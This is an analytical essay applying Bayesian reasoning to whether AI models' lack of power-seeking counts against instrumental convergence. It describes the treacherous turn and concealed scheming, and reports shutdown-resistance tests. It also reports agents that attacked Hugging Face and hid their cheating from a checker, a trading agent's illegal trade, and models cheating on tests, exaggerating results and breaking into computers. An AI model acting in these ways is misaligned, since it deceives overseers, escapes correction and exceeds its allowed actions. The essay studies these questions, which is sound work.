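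Epidemiologists have dealt with the same problem. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which the lights at home need a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is necessary, so each is fully responsible for the light, and the system contains "500% causality". Power-seeking is similar, since it needs every barrier to be missing. If several barriers are present, asking what percentage of its absence is due to one of them makes no more sense than asking what percentage of the darkness is due to a blown bulb during a power cut.

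Percentages can add up to 100% if they describe whole combinations of causes. Health researchers often estimate the fraction of a disease attributable to each exposure, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions may total more than 100%. It proposes dividing the cases among classes of combined causes instead. Four barriers, each either in place or not, allow 16 combinations, exactly one of which must be real. Grouping the combinations by the number of barriers in place gives the following probabilities after updating on the absence of power-seeking.

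| Barriers in place | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| One | 29.3% |
| Two | 39.9% |
| Three | 23.9% |
| Four | 5.3% |

The absence is overdetermined if two or more barriers are in place, which has a probability of 69%.

People can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that evidence with several good explanations supports none of them. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, by Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2018), reports three experiments in which people made this error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our "Fixed Pie" Approach to Truth* describes one of them. A chemical test had a 94% chance of coming back positive if a woman had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled a deck of cards, as she claimed. Participants correctly answered in only 40% of trials that a positive result supported both claims, and in about as many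 trials they said they couldn't tell.

Pilditch and colleagues point out that the woman might have handled both or neither. A positive result makes "neither" less likely, so it can support both claims at once. Likewise, the absence of power-seeking is evidence for all four barriers, even though it does not favour one over another.

Treating compatible explanations as exclusive does more harm for some purposes than for others. Schupbach and Glass ran ten million simulated cases at each of many levels of direct competition, and compared a correct model of two hypotheses with one that wrongly made them exclusive. When each hypothesis was at least three times as likely if the other was false as if the other was true, the wrong model picked the more probable one over 97% of the time. It was much worse at finding every hypothesis with a probability above 50%. Its accuracy on that task was already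 below 75% when each hypothesis was slightly less than twice as likely if the other was false, and fell to 35% when the hypotheses nearly implied each other. Treating the barriers to power-seeking as exclusive may therefore be good enough for an AI developer who wants to know only which is most likely, but not for a developer who wants to know what will still restrain a model after that barrier has gone.

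### Links between the barriers

Some barriers also compete directly. Training can suppress a tendency to seek power only if the tendency exists, and a model that doesn't plan for lasting outcomes has little tendency to suppress. Suppose the training barrier has a 10% chance of being in place if the goal-structure barrier is also in place, and a 70% chance otherwise, which keeps its overall chance at 40%. Once we have observed no power-seeking, learning that models lack lasting goals would cut our credence in the training barrier from 41% to 10%. If the two barriers were independent, it would fall only from 43% to 40%.

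Even explanations that compete strongly can both deserve belief if each has its own evidence. *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Schupbach, 2019) describes two burglars, Moriarty and Smith, who are enemies and rarely work together. Moriarty always leaves a pendant marked with an M, and Smith always floods the house. If the police find the pendant in a flooded house, they should conclude that both men were there, even if that seemed unlikely beforehand.

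The absence of power-seeking doesn't show which of the four barriers is responsible, because any of them would lead to the same absence. Evidence for a particular barrier has to come from other observations. A record of power-seeking fading during training could be evidence for suppression. Evidence for goal structure could come from a model that has the time and ability to gain power, has never been trained against doing so, and still doesn't try.

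For other barriers, evidence that one is in place is also evidence for another. This would be true of the horizon and goal-structure barriers if reinforcement learning on long tasks removes them together. Schupbach and Glass show that a strong enough link of this kind cancels indirect competition. In their example, hypotheses A and B each give the evidence a probability of 0.5 on their own, and indirect competition is cancelled when B has a 30% chance of being true if A is true and a 10% chance if A is false.

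A much weaker link is enough to stop the barriers from competing, because four possible barriers leave little support to compete for. With the starting figures, the horizon and goal-structure barriers stop competing if the goal-structure barrier has a 53.4% chance of being in place when the horizon barrier is, and a 46.6% chance when it is not. If those chances are 80% and 20%, evidence for one barrier strongly supports the other. Credence in the goal-structure barrier is then 55% after the absence is observed, and it rises to 80% if people learn that horizons are short or falls to 25% if they learn that horizons are long.

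Capability may belong to the same group. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, who have tested whether models resist shutdown, suggest this resistance may come partly from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The training that makes models more capable might then also incline them to protect themselves. If so, growing capability is a reason to doubt the other barriers, whereas if the barriers were independent, good behaviour from more capable models would be evidence for them.

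### Temporary and lasting explanations

The forecast that the AI systems people build will probably seek power depends on which barriers to power-seeking will last. Low capability will not last if models keep improving. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* accepts that today's models lack the planning ability to preserve themselves in any meaningful way, but argues that the tendency is real and won't disappear just because models are too weak to act on it. If the absence of power-seeking makes someone more confident that today's models are weak, that added confidence gives them no reason to expect less power-seeking later.

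Suppose that the goal-structure barrier will last if it is in place now, and that the other three barriers will soon be gone. If Goal Pursuit is true, the forecast is then true exactly when the goal-structure barrier is missing. With the starting figures and independent barriers, the absence of power-seeking raises credence in that barrier from 50% to 53%, so credence in the forecast falls from 50% to 47%. Someone who starts with 50% credence in Goal Pursuit, and thinks the forecast is false without it, goes from 25% to about 23%. If they knew that the three temporary barriers were already missing, the same absence would lower their credence in the forecast from 25% to about 6%.

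The effect is greater when several barriers may last, because the absence of power-seeking supports a group of explanations more strongly than any one of them. Suppose the horizon, training and goal-structure barriers would all last, and only weakness is temporary. If Goal Pursuit is true, the forecast can then come true only if all three lasting barriers are missing. The forecast's probability falls from 15% to 9.6%, a drop of more than a third.

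People who agree on every figure for current models can therefore still draw different conclusions from the models' good behaviour. One person may think that training will keep working as models improve, but that lasting goals will inevitably emerge. Another may think that developers will never have much reason to build systems with lasting goals, but that training will fail on a sufficiently clever model. Each should lower their credence in the forecast only as far as the absence of power-seeking is evidence for the barriers they expect to last.

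When barriers are linked, news that would otherwise be reassuring can raise credence in the forecast. Suppose again that only the goal-structure barrier will last and that Goal Pursuit is true, and that people learn models now have long horizons but still don't seek power. If the barriers are independent, credence in the forecast falls from 47% to 43%, because with one explanation gone, the goal-structure barrier is more likely to explain the absence of power-seeking. If the horizon and goal-structure barriers have the 80% and 20% link, the same news raises credence from 45% to 75%, because whatever lengthened the models' horizons has probably given them lasting goals too.

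## Whether the theory predicted this absence in advance

A defender of instrumental convergence can explain almost any absence of power-seeking by assigning a high enough probability to the barriers that would prevent it. If earlier writers had already said that weak, short-sighted or well-trained systems would behave well, the absence is little evidence against the theory. But defenders who called the barriers probable only after the models turned out to be well behaved should use the probabilities they would have given beforehand.

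Suppose that ten years ago a defender of the thesis would have put the chance of visible power-seeking by now at 30% if the thesis was true. Its absence would then lower a 50% credence in the thesis to 41.4%. If the chance was instead 6%, as in the barrier model's starting figures, the credence would fall only to 48.7%. Much of the public argument over AI risk is about which figure better represents what the theory used to imply.

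### The charge of failed prediction

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a strong form of the charge. The paper, by the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think the book's theory most naturally predicts such plots. They argue that if the theory makes predictions only about superintelligent AI, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

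Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

The comparison is a good argument against treating friendliness as sinister, but not as good an argument against treating it as weak evidence. A shop assistant's smile is some evidence of how she feels, but weaker evidence than a friend's smile, because smiling is part of her job.

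Critics also argue that a theory that allows anything to happen before superintelligence should become less credible relative to one that confidently predicts what we see now. The arithmetic supports them. If one theory gives a 50% chance of seeing no power-seeking by now, its rival gives a 99% chance, and we start out thinking the two are equally likely, then seeing none lowers the first theory's probability from 50% to 33.6%.

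But a defender of the theory made a more definite claim in one LessWrong exchange, that AI would look great until it led to disaster. If a theory gives a 95% chance of good behaviour for now, seeing models behave well lowers credence in it only slightly, to 49%. Such a theory differs from its rival mainly in what it predicts for later, and the defender accepted that another 20 or 30 years of human survival would count against his view.

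His critic replied that the ideas behind the classic case for AI risk had made predictions about current systems, and that several had failed. If human goals were very hard to specify, making GPT-4 helpful should have been very hard. If it were very hard for an AI to reason about its own future behaviour, Constitutional AI should have gone badly, but it worked fairly well. In that method, a model judges possible training examples by written principles such as "be nice". And if training on many tasks favoured a single unified goal, today's large networks should already show signs of one.

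These failed predictions are stronger evidence against the whole case for catastrophe than against instrumental convergence. Someone can accept that human goals are easier to specify than Yudkowsky thought and still expect a capable agent with lasting goals to seek power. Only the prediction about unified goals bears closely on the conditional reading of Goal Pursuit. Its failure mostly supports the goal-structure barrier, and is stronger evidence against the forecast that the systems people build will seek power than against the conditional reading.

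### What earlier writers said about weak systems

Another defender on LessWrong said that the original arguments never predicted takeover attempts by AI at current levels of ability, and offered to weaken or retract this claim if anyone found a single counterexample. A critic replied that writers who explain a theory often explain what it does not predict. The critic argued that if the original writers never said a merely human-level AI would not attempt a takeover, nobody can tell whether they predicted that it would.

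When the critic asked for a text, the defender quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky says that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future could neither greatly help nor greatly harm humanity. This predicts that weak systems won't take over, but not that they won't try. It doesn't answer the critic's complaint that models which make so many mistakes should sometimes have made botched attempts.

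Bostrom was more explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described a "treacherous turn". An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they might shut it down or alter it if it revealed what it wanted. As it gets smarter, it cooperates more convincingly, and it acts on its real goals only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom concluded that good behaviour during testing could not show that such a system was safe. He published this argument years before there were modern chatbots to test, so he did not devise it to explain their good behaviour.

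However, the treacherous turn does not predict that every weak system will behave well. To wait for a better opportunity, an AI has to understand that people are watching it, that they would object to its goals, and that its position will improve. A much simpler system has no strategy to hide. Between these two levels of ability, we might expect agents that seek power but are too clumsy to conceal it, much as small children lie before they can lie well.

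The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso made a similar point in 2025, arguing that alignment, meaning AI that does what its developers intend, was basically happening. To the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over, he replied that they were also too weak to hide scheming in their written reasoning, and nobody had seen them scheming to take over the world. He asked why models would suddenly start considering a takeover later if they had never done so before, even though their training data was full of the idea.

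A defender of the theory can answer that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it decides, or that the models of 2025 did not yet plan for lasting outcomes. The second answer is better, but it means the treacherous turn can't explain the absence of power-seeking, because a model without lasting goals has no reason to behave well now in order to seek power later.

In the barrier model, concealment lowers the chance of detection, which matters little to someone who already believes in four barriers but much more to someone who believes in none. If concealment halves that chance from 0.8 to 0.4, the credence of the person who believes in no barriers falls to 37.7% instead of 16.8%.

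The incidents of 2026 fit the treacherous turn poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to hide their cheating, but they acted long before they were strong enough to get away with it. A defender of the theory can consistently use the treacherous turn to explain the earlier absence of power-seeking and also count the attack as a successful prediction, if they expected some agents to wait and others to act too early. But someone who expected both has spread their probability over more outcomes, so either outcome supports their view less than it would support a view that predicted only that outcome.

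### Whether current models are within the theory's scope

Some defenders say that what happens before superintelligence should count neither for nor against a theory about what happens after it. One compared this to someone who has a theory of good moves in Go and also dabbles in chess. A strange chess move is no evidence about how well that person understands Go.

The proposer of this defence openly accepted that if present behaviour lies outside the theory's scope, present misbehaviour cannot support the theory either. Defenders who take this view therefore cannot use the July attack as confirmation. People would have to judge the theory on its arguments alone, and anyone who finds those arguments weak would have no reason to change their mind until superintelligence arrived.

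Scope is also a matter of degree. Chess and Go are different games, but future AI may well grow out of today's models. One critic gave at least a 50% chance that advanced systems will be language models with extra software around them, or natural outgrowths of such models. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that current models are the wrong kind of system, and sees no other barrier to their seeking power. The absence of power-seeking then lowers their credence in instrumental convergence from 50% to 37.7%. They could ignore the absence only if they were nearly certain that today's models are irrelevant.

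### Why a sighting can count for more than an absence

Yudkowsky himself popularised the principle that critics most often use against his side, conservation of expected evidence. It is the rule behind the silent smoke alarm: if a sign would raise credence, its absence must lower it. In symbols,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Nobody can therefore expect a set of observations to move them in one direction only. If they did, they should have moved already.

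In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human vices, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. By conservation of expected evidence, if these cases support the theory, then every model that had the opportunity to behave like that and didn't must count against it, at least slightly.

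The amounts need not match, though. The barrier model starts with a 6% probability of seeing power-seeking if the thesis is true and 1% if it is false. Someone with 50% credence in the thesis therefore gives seeing power-seeking a probability of 3.5%, the average of the two.

| Result | Probability beforehand | Credence in H afterwards | Change | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking seen | 3.5% | 85.7% | up 35.7 points | up 1.25 points |
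| None seen | 96.5% | 48.7% | down 1.3 points | down 1.25 points |

The rise is about 28 times as large as the fall but about 28 times less likely, so the two balance. Similarly, a lottery player expects to lose a small amount on each draw, but would gain a large amount if she won.

Defenders are therefore entitled to say that good behaviour should lower their credence in the theory only a little and that a clear case of power-seeking should raise it a lot, but only if they thought a clear case unlikely. The more strongly someone claims that the theory led them to expect the July attack, the more their credence should have fallen during the years before it.

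A LessWrong writer who was puzzled by growing optimism argued that the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) justified only a small update. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He thought it had been obvious about three years earlier that RLHF would seem to work for quite a long time, so he had already taken its continued success into account. When another reader asked whhe had given any probability to RLHF failing by now, he said he had given it some, but not much. He conceded that he had never written down forecasts for particular levels of capability.

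Without such a record, it's hard to tell whether a small update reflects weak evidence or reluctance to change one's mind. One participant in the discussion thought that models had generalised good behaviour better than people might have expected in 2022, and put the update at about one bit. One bit of evidence against a claim halves its odds, which would lower a credence of 50% to 33%. That is a much larger fall than the one in the table, although he was judging how well training generalises rather than whether capable agents seek power.

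### Missing fossils

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" was credited to the geologist Dugald Bell in its first known printed use, in 1895. Two years later, Bell argued from missing evidence. Some of his colleagues thought that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the out-of-place boulders there. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found hardly any. His argument was sound because the traces should have been so common.

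In Sober's analysis, failing to find an intermediate fossil counts against the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor, but usually only very slightly, because fossils form so rarely. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of missing evidence.

Suppose an intermediate creature certainly existed if the two species share an ancestor, and that there is a 1% chance that something like it existed if they don't. Suppose also that if such a creature existed, an expedition has a one in 1,000 chance of finding its fossil. Finding one is then 100 times as likely under common ancestry, so it raises a 50% credence in common ancestry to 99%. Finding none lowers the 50% credence to 49.98%.

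In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, Strevens (2008) points out another difference between finding something and not finding it. He accepts that a failed search is evidence of absence, but proposes that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" makes sense if it means *objective* evidence, the kind whose strength investigators can agree on.

The same fossils illustrate his reasoning. Suppose a second biologist thinks the chance of fossilisation and discovery is one in two. She still agrees with her colleague that a find is 100 times as likely under common ancestry as without it, because that chance multiplies both probabilities and cancels out. It does not cancel when the expedition finds nothing, so her credence in common ancestry then falls from 50% to 33.4%, while her colleague's hardly moves.

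Strevens thinks that agreement about the direction of evidence is of little use to science without some agreement about its strength. After a failed search for a creature, one investigator will conclude that it probably never existed, and another that they haven't looked nearly hard enough. In the dispute about AI, most people who accept Bayes' rule should likewise agree that good behaviour counts against instrumental convergence, but they disagree about how strongly because they disagree about the barriers.

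Positive evidence is less objective for AI than for fossils. If people are equally likely to notice power-seeking whatever causes it, the chance of detection doesn't affect how strongly a sighting supports the theory. The barriers still matter, because power-seeking with another cause may not need the same conditions. For example, a model playing a power-hungry character needs no lasting goals of its own. So people can disagree about how strongly even a clear sighting supports the theory, as with the July attack.

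Strevens was interpreting the slogan rather than defending it, and he admits that the view behind it may go too far. Taken strictly, it would mean that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against something's existence unless the search covered every possible place. He also says that objectivity comes in degrees. This suggests that measurement can make the evidence from AI more objective, because narrowing the range of reasonable views about a barrier also narrows the range of reasonable views about what good behaviour shows. For example, measurements of how long a task models can complete have already made it harder to insist that they are too weak to take over a server.

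Sober points out that an expedition that finds no intermediate fossil usually finds other fossils. He argues that a scientist should use the full description of what it found, because that may favour a different hypothesis from the bare statement that no intermediate turned up. Both sides in the AI dispute tend to overlook this. "No power-seeking" is likewise a poor summary of how models behave. They cheat on tests, exaggerate their results and break into computers to finish assigned tasks, but they have shown no lasting ambitions in doing so. That record fits rather well with the theory that models are like eager, badly graded workers, and much less well with the theory that they are like indifferent but obedient tools. Both theories would lead us to expect few bids for lasting power.

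### How a theory and its assumptions share the blame

Instrumental convergence predicts what a chatbot will do only if we also assume that none of the four barriers is in place. Philosophers call this an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that a theory needs before it predicts anything observable. If the prediction fails, we can infer only that the theory or at least one of the added assumptions is false. This is the Quine–Duhem problem, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine and the physicist Pierre Duhem.

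Bayesians have a standard way of dividing the blame, but Strevens's *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that it begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. He proposes instead to isolate what the failed prediction shows by refuting the combination. Write H for the theory and A for the auxiliaries, and suppose they are independent. Learning only that H and A are not both true changes the probability of H to

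P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

Swapping H and A gives the new probability of the auxiliaries. Whichever of H and A was less probable to begin with loses the larger share of its probability.

Let A be the claim that nothing was stopping current models from seeking power and that somebody would have noticed if they had. The starting figures give A a probability of only 6%. Learning that H and A are not both true lowers H from 50% to 48.5% and A from 6% to 3.1%, so A loses about half its probability while the theory loses only 3% of its own. (The barrier model gives 48.7% for H because it also allows for power-seeking with an unrelated cause.) For someone who had given A a probability of 80%, H falls from 50% to 16.7% and A falls only to 66.7%, so the result counts mostly against the theory.

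So who should give up what depends on how plausible the auxiliary assumptions were before the prediction failed. Two cases from astronomy show why we should neither always keep the theory nor always drop it. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

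Le Verrier made both proposals after the awkward evidence was known, but astronomers could test them by looking for the planets. Researchers can test each proposed barrier to power-seeking in a similar way. If low capability is responsible, power-seeking should appear as models become more capable. If short tasks are responsible, it should appear when tasks get longer. If training suppressed it, researchers should find it in versions saved before the suppression. If goal structure is responsible, it should appear as reinforcement learning gives models lasting goals. If none of these tests finds power-seeking, a defender who proposes a fifth barrier is in Le Verrier's position with Vulcan.

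### Which barriers came before the evidence

The date a barrier was first proposed doesn't by itself affect how probable it is. If good evidence shows that current models have no lasting goals, it doesn't matter that nobody mentioned this in 2012. But people who have just seen a prediction fail are tempted to overrate whatever would excuse it. This is less of a concern for a barrier that earlier writers had already described.

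| Barrier | What earlier writers said | What this left open |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Bostrom expected the thesis to fit more intelligent agents better, and expected weak ones to cooperate | How capable an agent would have to be before it made visible attempts |
| Short horizons | Bostrom's argument about survival starts from a goal that reaches into the future, and Turner and colleagues found power useful mainly to patient agents | How long useful AI systems would work on short tasks |
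| Training | Omohundro's drives appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them | How easily developers could counteract them |
| Goal structure | Bostrom's thesis was about agents with final goals | Whether the most capable systems would be such agents |

All four barriers have some basis in the early texts. But Bostrom and Omohundro stated them as conditions and didn't predict that the conditions would go unmet for years in the most capable systems anyone had built. Similarly, a doctor who says that a drug works only if patients take it daily hasn't predicted that it will fail in a trial unless she also says that the patients will skip doses.

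Low capability comes closest to a real prediction, because everyone expected AI to be weak before it was strong. But it is also the barrier that explains least about the absence of small bids for power by late 2026. Goal structure has the weakest claim to having been predicted. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, and the explanation that systems trained by imitation are consequence-blind depends on how those models work. This doesn't make the explanation false or ad hoc, since the way the models were trained is independent evidence for it. But the early texts deserve little credit for predicting good behaviour that resulted from consequence-blindness.

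Training is the most awkward barrier for defenders. Omohundro allowed for it in advance, but many later writers expected it to be difficult. Defenders can keep the conditional reading of Goal Pursuit by saying that training has worked well so far, but then they have to admit that one of the main reasons for fearing the forecast has held up worse than expected.

### When current methods are supposed to fail

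Barnett had earlier challenged defenders to say when RLHF would stop working. He argued that the breaking point matters a great deal. If RLHF keeps working up to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, or well past it, people could use well-behaved AI systems of human ability to help them align slightly smarter ones. If it fails far below human level, they would have no such help. Someone who learns nothing from RLHF's success so far must therefore either deny that the breaking point matters or have known it beforehand, and Barnett was sceptical of anyone who claimed to have known it. He asked for a prediction that people could check in two to ten years, and said that the answer "at superintelligence" would disappoint him.

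One defender replied that he wasn't changing his view much because events had gone as he expected. He expected RLHF to fail in opaque systems that were highly agentic and aware of their own situation to a high degree. He said GPT-4 was opaque but not very agentic, and probably had a medium level of situational awareness. He added that the failure would not look like a stupid chatbot taking requests too literally, because a system with all three traits wouldn't be stupid.

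This answer gives conditions without a threshold, but it has become more useful with time. By late 2026, leading models worked on tasks that take people days, and they often recognised when they were being tested. Because they fit his description much better than GPT-4 had, their good behaviour should lower his confidence in the theory more than GPT-4's did, and their bad behaviour should raise it more. The agents that hid their cheating from a checker they expected give his view some support, although they were cheating only for a test score.

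Garriga-Alonso, who was optimistic in 2025, argued that it was really difficult to prompt a model into being dishonest, and that in the known cases it was fairly clear to the model that it should lie. In one case, a simulated trading agent made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The rate of misbehaviour fell to almost 0% when the instructions discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it. He took this as a sign that the model was trying to do what people wanted.

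Several readers said this didn't match their experience. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked like exactly what he needed. When he insisted on real quotations, it invented more. Another reader thought the model was filling a gap with plausible text, as it would invent a realistic weather report if its weather service failed. Garriga-Alonso granted that this behavior might be hard to remove and said it changed his view a little. Neither side claimed that the false quotations were part of a plan to gain power. The quotations are evidence about how reliably training produces honesty, and so about how much to trust the training barrier later.

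Yudkowsky and Soares have also accepted small updates in the optimists' direction. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write flawed code, and the models also declared themselves to be Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. This suggests that good behaviours may also occur together, so that training a model to act well in one respect could improve it in many others. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one", and take it as evidence that relatively weak AI may be more useful than expected.

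It gives two reasons why the result matters little for superintelligence. First, the model's internal idea of goodness is probably only roughly right. It might put too much weight on social consensus, for example, and a superintelligence that pursued it single-mindedly would go wrong. Second, a model can have an idea of goodness without being motivated by it. ChatGPT would say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions itself. On this view, what matters is the machinery that determines which character the model plays, and a well-behaved character is weak evidence about that machinery.

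Someone on LessWrong asked whether any present evidence could shift such a view much. One person who shared Yudkowsky's worries answered that he would be impressed if models scored close to zero for misbehaviour in the safety tests they can already take, or if people came to understand completely how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. He said that neither would probably change his overall view, but that both would change his expectations substantially. Another worried reader warned against the first criterion because developers can reduce a measured failure rate by making the remaining failures harder to detect.

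These answers reflect a disagreement about whether the decisive evidence can arrive in time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first attempt. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range in between. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, where people can see and correct problems.

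If they are right about that range, it is also where the theory can make predictions that people could check before it is too late. A defender could say, for instance, that if Goal Pursuit is true, there is a 40% chance that an AI will make an unprompted and visible bid for lasting resources within a year of AI agents being able to work unsupervised for a month. If the chance of seeing no such bid is 99% when Goal Pursuit is false, a year without one should lower a 50% credence in Goal Pursuit to 37.7%, and a bid should raise it to about 98%.

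## Ways of counting the same reassurance twice

A year in which no AI makes a bid for power is one piece of evidence, but people can easily count it several times. They read about it in a company's report, hear an expert explain it, notice it when they use a chatbot, and feel more reassured each time. This is double-counting because they are treating these as independent pieces of evidence when they depend on one another.

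*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an everyday example. You want to know whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow, and your friends Alex and Jessie both expect one. If they judged separately, Jessie's opinion adds to Alex's, but if both were repeating the same radio forecast, it adds nothing. Suppose you thought a storm 20% likely, and the forecast is four times as likely to predict a storm when one is coming as when none is. Counting the forecast once raises your estimate to 50%, while counting it twice raises it to 80%.

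For any two observations, the combined likelihood ratio is

LR(E1 and E2) = LR(E1) × LR(E2, given E1)

where the last term is the ratio that the second observation has for someone who already knows the first. Double-counting replaces that term with the ratio the second observation would have had on its own. The replacement is harmless only if the observations are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that many philosophers have settled for a weaker condition, that the two methods use different materials or rest on different theories. Two thermometers of quite different design can still both read too high because they stand in the same patch of sun.

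The combined strength of independent pieces of evidence also depends on how one measures support. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson finds that many Bayesian measures meet some basic requirements suggested by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, but that further natural constraints rule out all but a very small class. With likelihood ratios, one can test whether two observations are independent evidence by checking whether the second keeps the same ratio once the first is known.

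### Updating once for each explanation

Suppose a man reads four essays on why AI models don't seek power. The first attributes the absence of power-seeking to low capability. Treating that as the only possible barrier, he gives the absence a likelihood ratio of 0.606 and lowers his credence in the conditional reading of Goal Pursuit from 50% to 37.7%. The second essay cites short horizons, and he updates by the same ratio again. He does the same after the third, on goal structure, and uses a ratio of 0.525 after the fourth, on training. The four ratios multiply to 0.117, which lowers his credence to 10.5%.

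| Essays read so far | His credence | Credence from one joint update |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Capability and horizon | 26.9% | 44.7% |
| Capability, horizon and goal structure | 18.2% | 47.6% |
| All four | 10.5% | 48.7% |

He has updated four times on a single observation. His calculations also contradict one another, because each assumes that the other three barriers are missing. Worse, he moves in the wrong direction after the first essay. Each further essay gives him another reason why models might behave well even if the thesis is true, so it should bring his credence back towards 50%. He should instead put all the barriers into one formula and update once.

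### Treating many models as separate trials

The same mistake is harder to spot when there really are many observations. Suppose 50 models have clean records, and each record alone would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Multiplying the 50 ratios lowers a credence of 50% to about 7%. But this treats the records as independent, and models resemble one another, so whatever restrains one probably restrains many of the rest.

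Statisticians who run surveys have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their usual correction starts with the correlation r between any two results, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short derivation for repeated samples from a model. Score each of n results as 1 or 0, with a probability s of scoring 1. A single score then has a variance of s(1 − s), and each pair of scores has a covariance of r × s(1 − s). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

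s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent results, it would be s(1 − s)/n. The n correlated results therefore fix the average only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 models and a correlation of r = 0.5, the effective number is 50/25.5, or about two. With 500 models and the same correlation, it would still be about two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

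The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative, but studies of other behaviour have found similar figures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Choosing only the best model from each family made the panel slightly less independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

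Repeated answers from one model add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same item were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, doubling the ratings from 10 to 20 raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies. It suggests three possible reasons: the models learn from much of the same internet text, their developers use similar training from human feedback, and they share a basic architecture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that those from the same company tended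 to make more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and, where it was known, architecture. If restraint follows the same pattern, a new generation of models may provide fewer independent trials than the last. Nobody has measured the correlation for power-seeking, though, and having so few cases would make that difficult.

Reassuring results are also linked when they come from shared tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that test prompts often come from a small number of templates. If each template yields 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, a set of prompts provides as much evidence as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial.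 And if a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts a single policy of behaving well, any number of tests can reveal only that policy.

We also learn less from each repeated search of the same models. With the barrier model's starting figures, a first search has a 6% chance of finding power-seeking if the thesis is true. If it finds none, the chance that nothing is restraining the models falls from 7.5% to 1.6%, so a second, equally thorough search would find power-seeking only about 1.3% of the time.

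The effective-number formula is a rough guide. Leslie Kish proposed it on intuitive grounds, and *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) later justified it with a statistical model. The formula assumes that every pair of results is about equally correlated, which is doubtful when some models are closely related and others are not. It also describes the variance of an average, whereas the evidence here depends on the probability of finding no cases. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, in which all the results share an underlying rate that is itself uncertain.

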